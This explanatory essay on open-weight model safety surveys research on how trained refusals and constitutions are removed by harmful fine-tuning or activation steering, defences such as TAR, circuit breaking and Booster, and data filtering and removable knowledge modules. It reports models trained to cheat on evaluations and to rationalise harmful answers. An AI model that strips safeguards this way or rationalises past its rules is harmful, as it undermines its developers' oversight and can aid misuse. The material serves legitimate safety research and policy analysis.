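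Such a model would be little use to a fraudster who wants help writing emails, because it would mislead him too. It would be more useful on a fake version of the hospital's website, where he is the deployer and the victims are the users. Training is not essential for this, since GLM 4.5 Air produced the malevolent training answers simply because the researchers had put the constitution in its instructions. Training makes the character harder for a suspicious user to break.

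The test case therefore counts only partly against open weights. It shows that the tool helps a deployer with bad intentions as much as it helps the hospital. With a closed model, that deployer would have to show the provider his constitution, either in the instructions or in the fine-tuning data, and the provider could close his account.

### After someone else retrains the model

A fraudster who wants to avoid the hospital's principles can download the original model, which never had them. He could retrain the hospital's version only if the hospital published it. Durability matters more to a group like the Apertus team, which wants its principles to reach other people's copies.

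The best evidence is from Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never cheat on an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six particular cheeses. They included the last two because the original model had no such preferences, which made it clear that the training had worked. They then trained the model further, rewarding it for breaking the rules.

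In one experiment, researchers rewarded harmful answers to requests disguised in a certain way. Halfway through, the model with the constitution gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the original model after the same training. By the end, the two were about equal. Also rewarding the model for following its constitution on other requests slowed the change, but the rate of harmful answers still reached 65%. A model whose constitution had no rule against harm changed about as slowly, so that rule did not cause the delay.

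*A Few Steps Further* (2026) points out that whoever retrains a released model decides how long to train it after seeing the defence. A defence that only delays the removal of trained behaviour therefore does little to stop someone determined. The next section covers this removal in more detail.

The constitution still affected the model's written reasoning. Before 92% of its harmful answers, this reasoning included an argument that the model's rules did not apply, for example because a homemade blade is "just a small weapon". For the original model, the figure was only 34%. A deployer who reads the reasoning could treat such arguments as a warning sign, but a fraudster has no reason to look for them. Reminding the model of its constitution, in its instructions or at the start of its reasoning, did not restore its refusals.

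Some good behaviour also survived in areas the new training didn't cover. After learning to cheat on programming tasks, the models with a constitution still cheated about half as often as the original model on written tasks of a different kind. After learning to answer the disguised requests, they lied barely more than before, while the original model lied more.

For the hospital, accidental damage is the more likely problem. Khursheed and colleagues found that further training often weakened the preference for America even when nothing in that training opposed it, although the preference about cheese mostly survived. It is hard to predict which principles will last, so the hospital should retest them all whenever it retrains its model. The study used one fairly small model and deliberately artificial rewards, and the proportions could differ with other models or rewards.

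### Putting the principles in the instructions

A customer of a closed model can write principles into the instructions that accompany every conversation, without access to its weights. *ConstitutionMaker* (2023) presents a tool for this. The user describes a chatbot and builds up a list of principles, and the tool puts both into the prompt before each reply. Changing a principle takes seconds and cannot make the model collapse.

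The evidence that training works better comes from models with 4 to 8 billion weights. Maiya and colleagues did not test the best closed models, which are far more capable and probably follow instructions more reliably. The near-tie in coherence on Gemma also suggests that the advantage of training depends on the model. The hospital could probably get most of what it wants from instructions, because its rules about doses and prescriptions are short and specific. It could also use both methods, as the Apertus team recommends. The team suggests including a summary of the charter in the model's standard instructions.

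Open weights offer more to a deployer that disagrees with the developer. Instructions to a closed model are added to the principles the provider has trained in, and they work only as far as the provider allows. A fine-tuning service lets the deployer train the model further, but the provider still decides which training it will accept. The Apertus team did not need any company's approval for its charter, and it could use other companies' open models to write and judge the training answers. This is good evidence for the July letter's claim that open weights help people develop safeguards, though most of it again comes from small models.

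## Removing trained refusals, and defences against removal

The refusals a developer trains into an open model wear off under further training about as easily as the constitution that Khursheed and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make refusals last longer. The best defences withstand weak attacks, but none has stopped a determined attacker, and some badly damage the model.

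### Why refusal training is shallow

A model gains most of its knowledge in its initial training on large amounts of text. Refusal training comes later and leaves that knowledge, such as chemistry or programming, in place. Someone who wants the model to answer questions about poisons can therefore remove the refusals without having to teach it any chemistry.

Refusal training mainly affects the first few words of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful requests to the chat version of Meta's Llama 2 7B, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version, which has had no refusal training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers made each of its answers start with "I apologize, but I cannot", that share fell to 2.1%. The same opening reduced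 the share for the base version of Google's Gemma 7B from 85.4% to 1.0%. In ordinary text, instructions rarely follow an apology, so the base models continued the refusal without having been trained to refuse.

A developer can thus get most of the visible safety by changing only the opening words, and ordinary refusal training does roughly that. Qi and colleagues measured how far the chat model differs from the base model at each position in a harmful answer:

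D = sum over possible next tokens of p_chat · log(p_chat / p_base)

Here p_chat and p_base are the probabilities that the two models give to a token. D is 0 where the models agree. Suppose the base model would open with a refusal 5% of the time and the chat model 95% of the time. If refusing and complying are the only two options, D is 2.65. If an answer has already begun to comply and both models are equally likely to continue, D at that point is 0. The real models showed a similar pattern, differing a lot in the first few tokens and little after that. Once something pushes a chat model past its usual opening, it behaves much like the base model.

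Nobody designed refusals to depend on the opening words of an answer. People who write training examples don't naturally write answers that start explaining how to build a bomb and then switch to a refusal. Later in training, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces the harmful middle of an answer, so training can't penalize it.

Shallowness also helps explain why removal is so quick. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama chat model on harmful examples, the biggest changes were again in the first few tokens. Six weight updates raised the model's share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

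Refusal also involves only a few dimensions of the model's activations. Arditi and colleagues reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that refusal in the chat models they studied depended on one direction, meaning one weighted combination of the thousands of numbers in the list h. Suppressing it made the models answer harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) later found families of such directions, spanning up to five dimensions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared eleven sets of refusals, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals of tasks the model can't do. It found a somewhat different direction for each, but pushing the activations along any of them had much the same effect on how often the model refused. These results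 loosen the original conclusion, but five dimensions out of thousands is still very few.

*Minionese* (2026), a review of this research, describes evidence that a model represents the harmfulness of a request separately from the refusal, and can still represent the harm after a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal. The hospital might therefore be able to use a probe to detect harmful requests even if the model's refusals have weakened, but it would have to check the probe after any fine-tuning.

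Developers can train a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues did this using example answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which made several kinds of jailbreak less effective. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that safety training in stages suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard training, and that the effect lasted well into the answer. Such training would help on the hospital's website, but it is less promising against the fraudster, because further training can change the middle of an answer as well as the beginning.

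### Twenty-one models and nine kinds of tampering

Until recently, each group that proposed a defence chose its own attacks and measure of success, so nobody could say which defence was best. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, KDD 2026) put 21 open-weight models through the same nine kinds of tampering. Sixteen were ordinary models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, and the other five were copies of the chat version of Llama 3 8B to which researchers had added defences. Six kinds of tampering train the model on harmful material, two train it on harmless text, and one alters its activations while it runs.

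After each attempt, the researchers gave the tampered model a set of harmful requests. A grading model recorded whether it refused, and rated how specific and how convincing each answer was on a scale from 1 to 5. The combined score runs from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) · (specific + convincing − 2) / 8

A refusal scores 0, and a fully detailed and convincing answer scores 1. After the malicious kinds of tampering, the undefended Llama 3 8B chat model averaged 0.85. It refused about 10% of the requests, and its ratings for detail and for how convincing its answers were averaged about 4.8.

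Tampering that removes a model's refusals can also damage its abilities. When Hossain and colleagues looked only for the highest harmfulness score, one Qwen model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell from 59% to 18%. A model this damaged complies with harmful requests but gives a criminal little useful help. The researchers therefore accepted a tampered model only if its MMLU-Pro score had fallen by no more than 10% of its original value. A model that started at 45%, for example, had to keep at least 40.5%. For every kind of tampering that involves training, they tried 40 variations on each model and reported the most harmful one that met this condition.

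Every model's worst-case score was above 0.74. For the ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion weights, it was between 0.86 and 0.90. Average scores for the six kinds of harmful training ranged only from 0.76 to 0.84, so a defence that blocks one method leaves several others that work nearly as well.

Meta had given its Llama models substantial safety training. After malicious tampering, the chat version of Llama 3 8B refused 10% of harmful requests, the same as the base version, so the safety training no longer had a measurable effect on refusals. The chat version's answers were slightly more detailed and convincing, probably because the same training had made it better at following instructions. The Qwen models showed the opposite pattern, with chat versions scoring a little lower than base versions after tampering, so it is hard to draw a general rule.

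Small models seemed more resistant than large ones mostly because they wrote worse answers. The smallest Qwen base model, with 0.6 billion weights, averaged 0.76 after malicious tampering, while the one with 8 billion averaged 0.84, but the two refused about equally often.

### Damage from harmless training

Training on harmless text also eroded refusals. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned the models on passages from books. The Llama 3 8B chat model then averaged 0.35 across the two kinds of harmless training, where higher is worse. That is far below the 0.85 for malicious tampering, but high enough to matter to users such as a hospital that wants to teach its model clinical abbreviations.

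The figure of 0.35 probably overstates the risk to a typical deployer. It comes from the most harmful of 40 variations, and a hospital would try only a few and choose the one that learned the abbreviations best. But the hospital wouldn't know it had picked a harmful one unless it tested the refusals afterwards.

The hospital can also protect the refusals during its own fine-tuning. It could mix examples of refusals into its training data, or use a method from Qi and colleagues that limits how far training shifts the probabilities of the first few tokens. Hossain and colleagues regard defences at this stage as mainly useful to companies that sell fine-tuning, because no one can impose them on a person who has downloaded the weights, such as the fraudster. But the hospital can choose to use them, because it wants its model to keep refusing.

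### Larger models, and what the scores leave out

Most of the study covered models with at most 8 billion weights. Hossain and colleagues also ran early tests on two larger models. They used one kind of harmful training on both and a second kind on the Qwen model.

| Model family | Kind of harmful training | Score with 8 billion weights | Score for the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, chat version | First | 0.83 | 0.93 (70 billion) |
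| Qwen3 | First | 0.81 | 0.86 (32 billion) |
| Qwen3 | Second | 0.89 | 0.88 (32 billion) |

There is no sign that a model's size protects it from tampering. The evidence is thin, however, because it covers only two models and at most two of the nine kinds of tampering, and the largest open models have far more than 70 billion weights.

The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes the results as covering "all 21 leading open-weight AI models tested", which makes the sample sound more impressive than it was. None of the 21 was close to the frontier in 2026, and five were variants of a single model. Eight of the sixteen ordinary models were base versions with little or no refusal training, so their high scores don't show how easily trained refusals can be removed. The relevant cases are the eight chat versions and the five defended models,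 all of which also failed.

The harmfulness score is also limited because it rewards specific, convincing answers without checking whether they are correct, so a confident recipe that wouldn't work can score close to 1. The rule about general ability reduces this problem, but a model can keep its MMLU-Pro score and still lack the knowledge of nerve agents that would make it dangerous. TamperBench is very good evidence that refusals can be removed, but weaker evidence of how much harm someone could do afterwards.

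The scores also depend on the grader. A second grading model gave the undefended Llama 3 8B chat model an average of 0.76 after malicious tampering instead of 0.85, though it ranked the models in largely the same order. The researchers tried a limited number of variations, so a patient attacker might find one more effective than any of theirs.

The study was also confined to refusals, so it says nothing about how well filtering the training data holds up.

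### Training against simulated tampering

A developer who expects people to attack the model after release can attack it first and train it to withstand the attack. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call their version of this Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR. It starts from a model that already refuses harmful requests and repeats four steps:

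1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on harmful data, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how far the tampered copy has stopped refusing.
3. Adjust the original model's weights so that a copy tampered with in the same way would refuse more often.
4. Adjust them also to keep the original's behaviour and activations on harmless text close to what they were, which is meant to preserve its abilities.

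In symbols, the training looks for weights W that make this quantity as small as possible:

a · average of R(attack(W)) + c · K(W)

R measures how badly the model fails to refuse after an attack, averaged over the simulated attacks. K measures how much ability the untampered model has lost. The developer sets the trade-off between durability and usefulness by choosing a and c.

The third step uses an approximation. An attack consists of many updates, and calculating exactly how a small change in the original weights would alter the end result would take too much computation. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore treat the attack as if it added a fixed shift to the weights. They find the change that would make the tampered copy safer and apply that same change to the original.

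They also used TAR to stop a model from giving out specialist knowledge. In one early attempt that failed, they rewarded the model for making the attacker's training error as large as possible. The model learned to make the error spike in the first few updates of an attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. Rewarding the model for being uncertain about its answers worked better, and this defence held throughout the simulated attack.

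In its original tests, TAR was much better at hiding knowledge than at preserving refusals. After tampering, a Llama 3 8B model defended with TAR answered 35% of a set of biosecurity questions correctly, compared with 70.5% for an undefended one and 25% for guessing. In the test of refusals, jailbreaks succeeded against the tampered model 63.9% of the time with TAR and 72.5% without it. This small gain came with a considerable drop in the model's conversation score, from 8.1 to 6.3 out of ten, before any tampering.

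TamperBench supports the same conclusion. Of the five defended models that Hossain and colleagues downloaded, the TAR model resisted tampering best. Its worst-case score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, and it still refused 38% of harmful requests after malicious tampering. But it scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro before any tampering, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so guessing would get 10%. Part of the loss came from the model often writing out an answer instead of giving its letter, but a more forgiving grader raised its score only to 24%.

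Tamper resistance protects people only if no equally good undefended model is available. A hospital would be unlikely to choose a defended model that had lost about half of its score on a general test. A fraudster wouldn't choose it either, since he could download an undefended model of the same size that is more capable and easier to tamper with.

### Disrupting harmful representations

Other defences work on the activations. Representation rerouting, also known as circuit breaking, trains a model so that harmful content produces activations unrelated to the ones it produced before. For harmful examples, the training reduces this error:

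L = max(0, cos(h_new, h_old))

The cosine is 1 if the new list of activations points the same way as the old one and 0 if the two are at right angles. At 0, the later layers no longer get the signals they need to produce a coherent harmful answer. A second term keeps the activations for harmless text close to their original values.

A later method, contrastive representation learning (CRL), extends this by training the model to produce similar activations for different harmful requests. The model then can't easily distinguish these requests, so it can't give a detailed answer to any of them.

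Both methods can work well against jailbreaks, and unlike TAR, they leave the model's abilities nearly intact. The table compares three copies of the Llama 3 8B chat model in TamperBench.

| Defence | MMLU-Pro score before tampering | Harmful requests refused after malicious tampering | Worst-case harmfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 10% | 0.88 |
| CRL | 45% | about 10% | 0.87 |
| TAR | 18% | 38% | 0.76 |

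CRL made no real difference to malicious tampering. It did help against harmless tampering, with an average score of 0.26 compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. Representation rerouting without the extension also left the refusal rate about the same as with no defence. In Tamirisa and colleagues' own comparison, representation rerouting did worse than no defence, with jailbreaks succeeding against the tampered model 84.8% of the time.

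This failure isn't very surprising, because the disruption is stored in the weights, and an attacker who retrains them can shift the activations back to something usable. It is also a little unfair to hold the failure against CRL, which was designed to defend against jailbreaks and changes to activations, not retraining.

### Weaker attacks

Other groups made the five defended models, but Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to two versions of Llama 3 8B and to Qwen3 8B. Their TAR models did less well than the published one. TAR lowered the average harmfulness score after malicious tampering from 0.85 to 0.79 on the Llama chat model and had no effect on the other two models. Two other defences cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, which is worse than guessing, and the tampered models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness. The researchers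 mostly used the settings recommended in the original papers, and they suspect that one of these two defences failed because of its training data or settings, not the idea behind it.

They had more success when they made the attack weaker. The weak version was short, and only 2% of its training data was harmful. They then searched for the settings at which each of two defences worked best against it. One was a variant of TAR, and the other was Booster, which adds a penalty to the developer's safety training:

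penalty = λ · [H(W) − H(W′)]

H is the model's error on harmful examples, so a low H means the model is good at producing harmful answers. W′ stands for the weights after one step of harmful training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is large if that step would reduce H a lot, so Booster steers the model towards weights from which an attacker's first step reduces H only a little.

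| Model and defence | Weak attack, no defence | Weak attack, tuned defence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B with Booster | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3 8B base version with Booster | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3 8B chat version with the TAR variant | 0.39 | 0.22 |

These are the most encouraging results in the study, especially for Qwen. The tuning also reduced the damage to general ability in five of six cases. With Booster, for example, the Llama chat model lost 8 points on MMLU-Pro instead of 14. But against the full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 with either defence, whether or not it was tuned.

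A weak attack like this is a fairly good model of an accident. Suppose the hospital fine-tunes on several thousand old messages, a few dozen of which contain dangerous advice that no one noticed. A defence like Booster could keep those few from undoing the refusals, but the fraudster has no reason to limit harmful examples to 2% of his training data.

### Thousands of steps or several hundred

Researchers usually measure tamper resistance by how much harmful fine-tuning a model can withstand before its guardrail fails. Casper and colleagues write in their March 2026 survey that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the strongest resistance Casper and colleagues know of is several hundred fine-tuning steps. Ordinary safety training and methods for making a model forget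 what it has learned fail within dozens of steps.

Part of this gap may come from different units, because one training step usually uses several examples. If each step uses ten, a model that resists 5,000 examples has resisted only 500 steps. But Hossain and colleagues say the inventors claimed resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, which would make the gap real and large.

Even honest inventors of a defence may be too optimistic about it, plausibly because they test it against attacks they can think of, which are often the same ones they had in mind when they designed it. Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against as many as 26 variations of harmful fine-tuning, more than most, and still reported that it was less reliable against attacks unlike those they had simulated in training. They thought further work could easily patch such weaknesses, but it hasn't been easy so far.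 *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* uses several case studies to warn against relying too heavily on such defences in their current state, and Hossain and colleagues add that unreliable testing has already led researchers to overturn earlier conclusions. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reported in 2026 that safeguards designed to withstand fine-tuning can also fail against changes that take less compute and involve no training.

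Counting the fine-tuning steps a defence withstands can overstate progress because, as Casper and colleagues point out, even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The most anyone would pay to remove a model's refusals is the cost of training a similar model without them. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours, which would cost about $4 million at two dollars an hour. A defence that made removal a hundred times more expensive would raise the price from tens of dollars to a few thousand, which might deter a curious teenager but not an organized gang.

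Skill may be a bigger obstacle than money, since a failed attempt can leave a model that no longer refuses requests but is useless. It is doubtful that this will last. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if a capable AI model can do the engineering, tamper resistance becomes mostly a matter of raising the attacker's costs. The argument is persuasive because AI agents can already do much of the work of training a model, and an attacker could use one open model to help alter another.

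Tse and colleagues, whose framework partly represents the views of a company that releases open models, say the aim is to make removing refusals take an effort closer to full retraining than to a few steps of fine-tuning. Defences have made little progress towards that aim. Against attacks as strong as those Hossain and colleagues used, the best result is a model that refuses about four requests in ten and has lost much of its general ability. Against accidents and weak attacks, a tuned defence can sometimes prevent most of the damage.

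Some researchers are trying to get around the problem. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) aims to stop a released model from later acquiring a chosen ability, even from training data that looks clean. Tse and colleagues also mention encrypting the weights so that no one can run or modify the model without authorized decryption, but no one has yet shown that this works at the scale of a frontier model. A model locked this way would lose much of what makes open weights attractive to the hospital, because someone else would again decide what the hospital may do with its own copy.

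### Research that needed the weights

Supporters of open weights can reasonably reply that researchers found these weaknesses by using open weights. Arditi and colleagues had to read and change activations to find the direction for refusal. Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their base versions, which companies with closed models rarely offer. Hossain and colleagues trained each of their 21 models more than 300 times. Sirisha Rambhatla, one of that study's senior researchers, told the University of Waterloo that open models "remain essential to AI research and accountability", and that the weaknesses may not be unique to them.

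Publishing a model's weights also lets outside researchers test its defences. Hossain and colleagues could measure the damage that TAR does to a model because Tamirisa and colleagues had published the defended weights. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. Without outside researchers, most such models would have no published tests of this kind.

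This research strongly supports the July letter's claim that open weights help people find vulnerabilities. It supports the claim that they help people develop safeguards less strongly, because people have found this weakness but not yet fixed it. The weakness also results largely from release, since a closed model's refusals seldom have to survive retraining by outsiders. Some of the research still helps closed models, because shallow refusals also make jailbreaks easier, and a provider can use Qi and colleagues' method to deepen its model's refusals.

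As with text classifiers, nearly all of this work used small models, here with 8 billion weights or fewer, so it is a weaker reason to release the most capable ones. Someone has to check whether defences that work on small models also work on large ones, but developers could leave that to the kind of vetted researchers NTIA had in mind. Z.AI, the Chinese company that co-wrote Tse and colleagues' framework, took a similar approach with its GLM-5.3 model in August 2026. Citing the risk of misuse, it first gave the model to vetted security partners in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

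## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the weights

An attacker can remove a model's refusal to explain how to make a virus more infectious without teaching it any virology, if it already learned the virology in training. If it didn't, the attacker has to teach it, and must first obtain a fair amount of written material on the subject.

A developer can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing the relevant documents from its training data. Unlearning takes less compute. It trains a finished model until the model seems to have lost the knowledge. Anyone with the weights can use this method, but it mostly suppresses the knowledge instead of erasing it.

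### Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, is the largest public test of filtering for this purpose. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Some models got all the data and others got filtered versions. The researchers used subjects such as virology and the genetic engineering of viruses as a stand-in for knowledge that helps with biological weapons. They measured the models' knowledge of these subjects with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions related to such weapons but harmless in themselves.

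The full filter worked in three steps:

1. An open model, Llama 3.3 70B, listed the key terms in 24,453 documents on the unwanted subjects.
2. A program searched all the training data for these terms. More than 90% of documents contained too few of them to need a closer look, and went straight into the training set.
3. A small language model, fine-tuned to recognize the unwanted subjects, read the remaining documents and discarded those that scored above a threshold.

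The classifier in the third step used less than 1% as much computation as training the model. A stricter version skipped that step and discarded every document the search had picked out, more than 8% of the total. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) put the filter's precision at 44%, meaning that over half of what it removed was harmless.

The filtered models showed no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP-Bio questions, so the researchers removed those that other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately. In the ordinary multiple-choice format, they did worse than the unfiltered model but better than models treated with circuit breaking.

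Filtering had a much clearer advantage when the models were tampered with. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of text about the unwanted subjects, over about 10,000 steps. Filtering withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as the best defences added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not improve the filtered models' scores on the unwanted subjects. This makes filtering useful to a hospital, which can weaken its model's refusals by accident but is unlikely to teach it weapons biology that way.

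The researchers also tried teaching the models falsehoods, in addition to withholding knowledge. They had Claude rewrite the documents with errors and mixed the altered versions into the training data. This did not help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

Filtering also did not stop the models from using information supplied in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to filtering largely prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also supplied the abstract.

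### The price of putting it back

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that fine-tuning the *Deep Ignorance* model for ten thousand steps would cost only about $50.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that getting the data is the harder part. They used a ready-made collection, and the group that created the WMDP collections and test questions reported spending over $200,000 on them. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. This is plausible for knowledge that nobody has written up clearly, but less plausible for published science, because an AI agent could gather published papers cheaply. The $200,000 also paid for the test questions, which an attacker doesn't need.

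Maiwald and colleagues tested data filtering on protein language models, which predict the building blocks of proteins instead of words, and which biologists use to study the effects of mutations. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights and left out all viral proteins. This made the larger models clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses, with almost no loss on other proteins. But databases of viral proteins are public, and fine-tuning on them restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model. The researchers concluded that filtering is not enough without control over either the models or the data. They were more hopeful about controlling data, because a model that had not seen a family of viruses learned little about it from other families.

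Filtering can also be more precise than discarding whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) treated medicine as the unwanted subject and blanked out only the medical tokens in each document. They then measured how much medical text each model with 1.8 billion weights needed to match an unfiltered one. Models trained with tokens blanked out needed 13 times as much text as models that had undergone unlearning, while models trained with whole documents discarded needed only 1.5 times as much. The advantage of filtering over unlearning therefore depends a great deal on how thorough the filter is.

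A model that lacks knowledge may still try to answer. One of Rathi and Radford's filtered models described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. On a hospital's website, that answer would be worse than a refusal. However, filtering can make refusal training more effective. After the same refusal training, the model with blanked-out tokens declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it still answered ordinary ones. But the model trained without medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

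Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, add active suppression to filtering. They removed the most medical fifth of the training data but kept some of it for a different use. After every 50 ordinary training steps, their program took one step in the wrong direction on medical text:

W ← W + c · η · ∂L/∂W

This is the usual training formula with the sign reversed, so the step makes the model worse at predicting medical text. The constant c sets the size of the step. For a model with about a billion weights, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical articles to undo the treatment, compared with 0.10 million for filtering alone and 0.15 million for filtering followed by unlearning. The advantage over filtering grew from 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. The model lost little general ability but got somewhat worse at biology.

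This is a large improvement, but from a very low base. At the usual rate of about six operations per weight per token, training on 2.09 million tokens would take less than a minute on one modern processor. The totals are far below the 305 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance*, partly because the models are smaller and probably also because the tests differ. Glarou and Jaggi's attacker only had to make the model predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model does, and some of that skill comes from learning their style. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer factual questions.

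### Knowledge in removable modules

Filtering dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data withholds it from every user, including vaccine researchers. Training a second model with that knowledge would cost as much again. Several groups have therefore tried to collect the knowledge in one part of a single model, so that the developer can remove that part.

In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues presented a method called selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia, reserving a small share of the weights for biology. Articles labelled as biology changed only the reserved weights, which the researchers set to zero at the end. Restoring the model's biology knowledge then took 350 steps of fine-tuning, the same as after strict filtering, compared with 50 after unlearning. The method made training on general knowledge about 6% slower.

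Its successor, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), handles several subjects at once. The research company AE Studio developed it with Anthropic, and it is presumably the kind of research Amodei had in mind when he wrote that removable modules might make open models safer. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe how it works:

1. Before training, the developer adds a small module to every layer of the model for each sensitive subject. The original part of the layer is called the core.
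2. When the model trains on general text, the core always learns. Now and then the program also switches on a random module, so that the core gets used to working with or without one.
3. When the model trains on, say, virology, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The virology module always learns from the result, but the core learns only some of the time. In the main experiment it learned from half of these batches.
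4. After training, the developer deletes the virology module from every layer.

The output of this part of a layer is a sum:

output = core(h) + m₁ · module₁(h) + m₂ · module₂(h) + …

Each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. A closed provider could set these switches separately for each customer. Before an open release, the developer has to delete the weights of any module that is off, because otherwise anyone could switch it back on.

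Roland and colleagues tested GRAM on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialized code. The main model had 800 million weights. They scored it against an ordinary model trained on everything. A score of 0.54 means a model predicts text on a subject as well as the ordinary model did 54% of the way through training. They then fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from each removed subject and scored it again. For unlearning, they used MaxEnt, which trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted text.

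| Method | General text | Subjects kept | Subjects removed | Removed subjects after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (five separate models) | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM (one model) | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Unlearning | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

Before retraining, unlearning looks like the most effective method. After retraining, the unlearned model performs almost as well as one that had no knowledge removed, while the GRAM and filtered models have changed little. This is strong evidence that unlearning hides knowledge. It is weaker evidence that GRAM would stop an attacker, because the retraining used only half a million tokens, about 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of the knowledge, even from filtered models.

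They repeated the experiment with virology at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. After retraining, the smallest GRAM model scored 1.09 on the removed subjects, a complete recovery, and the largest scored 0.45. Part of this improvement comes from the design of the test, because the attacker always had half a million tokens while the training data grew with the model. The scores are also relative, and Roland and colleagues point out that in absolute terms the bigger models are still better at the removed subjects.

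A simpler method did about as well as GRAM in the main test. The researchers trained a model on filtered data, then trained a separate small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, on each sensitive subject. A developer could publish the filtered model and keep the adapters private. GRAM did better when several subjects were switched on together, which matters mainly to a provider serving different customers. It also coped better with poor labels. When the researchers removed the labels from half the data, filtering scored 0.85 on the removed subjects and GRAM scored 0.60, where lower is better. This is apparently because a module that has begun to specialize in virology also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology. This could help with an open release, because nobody can label trillions of tokens perfectly.

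Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models and may never do so. Nobody has yet tested how well the modules still work if a developer then trains the model as a chatbot.

### Objections

The best-known attempt to filter an open model seems to have achieved little. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared the filtered model, gpt-oss, with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that had trained on about twice as much biology data. They first trained both models to stop refusing, so that refusals would not hide what the models knew. Gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. Casper and colleagues cite this as an example of ineffective filtering.

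OpenAI's case is better evidence against light filtering than against filtering in general. OpenAI reused an older filter for weapons-related material and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Most of the important facts will still appear many times in the remaining half, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every document on the subjects they targeted. The case does show that a developer can truthfully say it filtered its data when the filter made little difference. Casper and colleagues complain that developers rarely publish how much they removed, which makes such claims hard to judge.

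A more serious difficulty is entanglement, the overlap between dangerous and useful knowledge. To fix a security flaw, a programmer needs to understand how someone would exploit it, so a filter that removes material on hacking may also remove much of computer security. GRAM's results differ a lot by subject. Roland and colleagues report that with only the virology module on, the model scored 0.07 for Lisp, 0.65 for nuclear physics and 0.76 for cybersecurity. It could hardly write Lisp, but it had learned from general text and code much of what it needed to predict cybersecurity papers. Because these were academic papers, the score is little direct evidence of an ability to break into computers. The results do suggest that deleting a module will work better for a narrow subject than for one that shares most of its content with ordinary programming.

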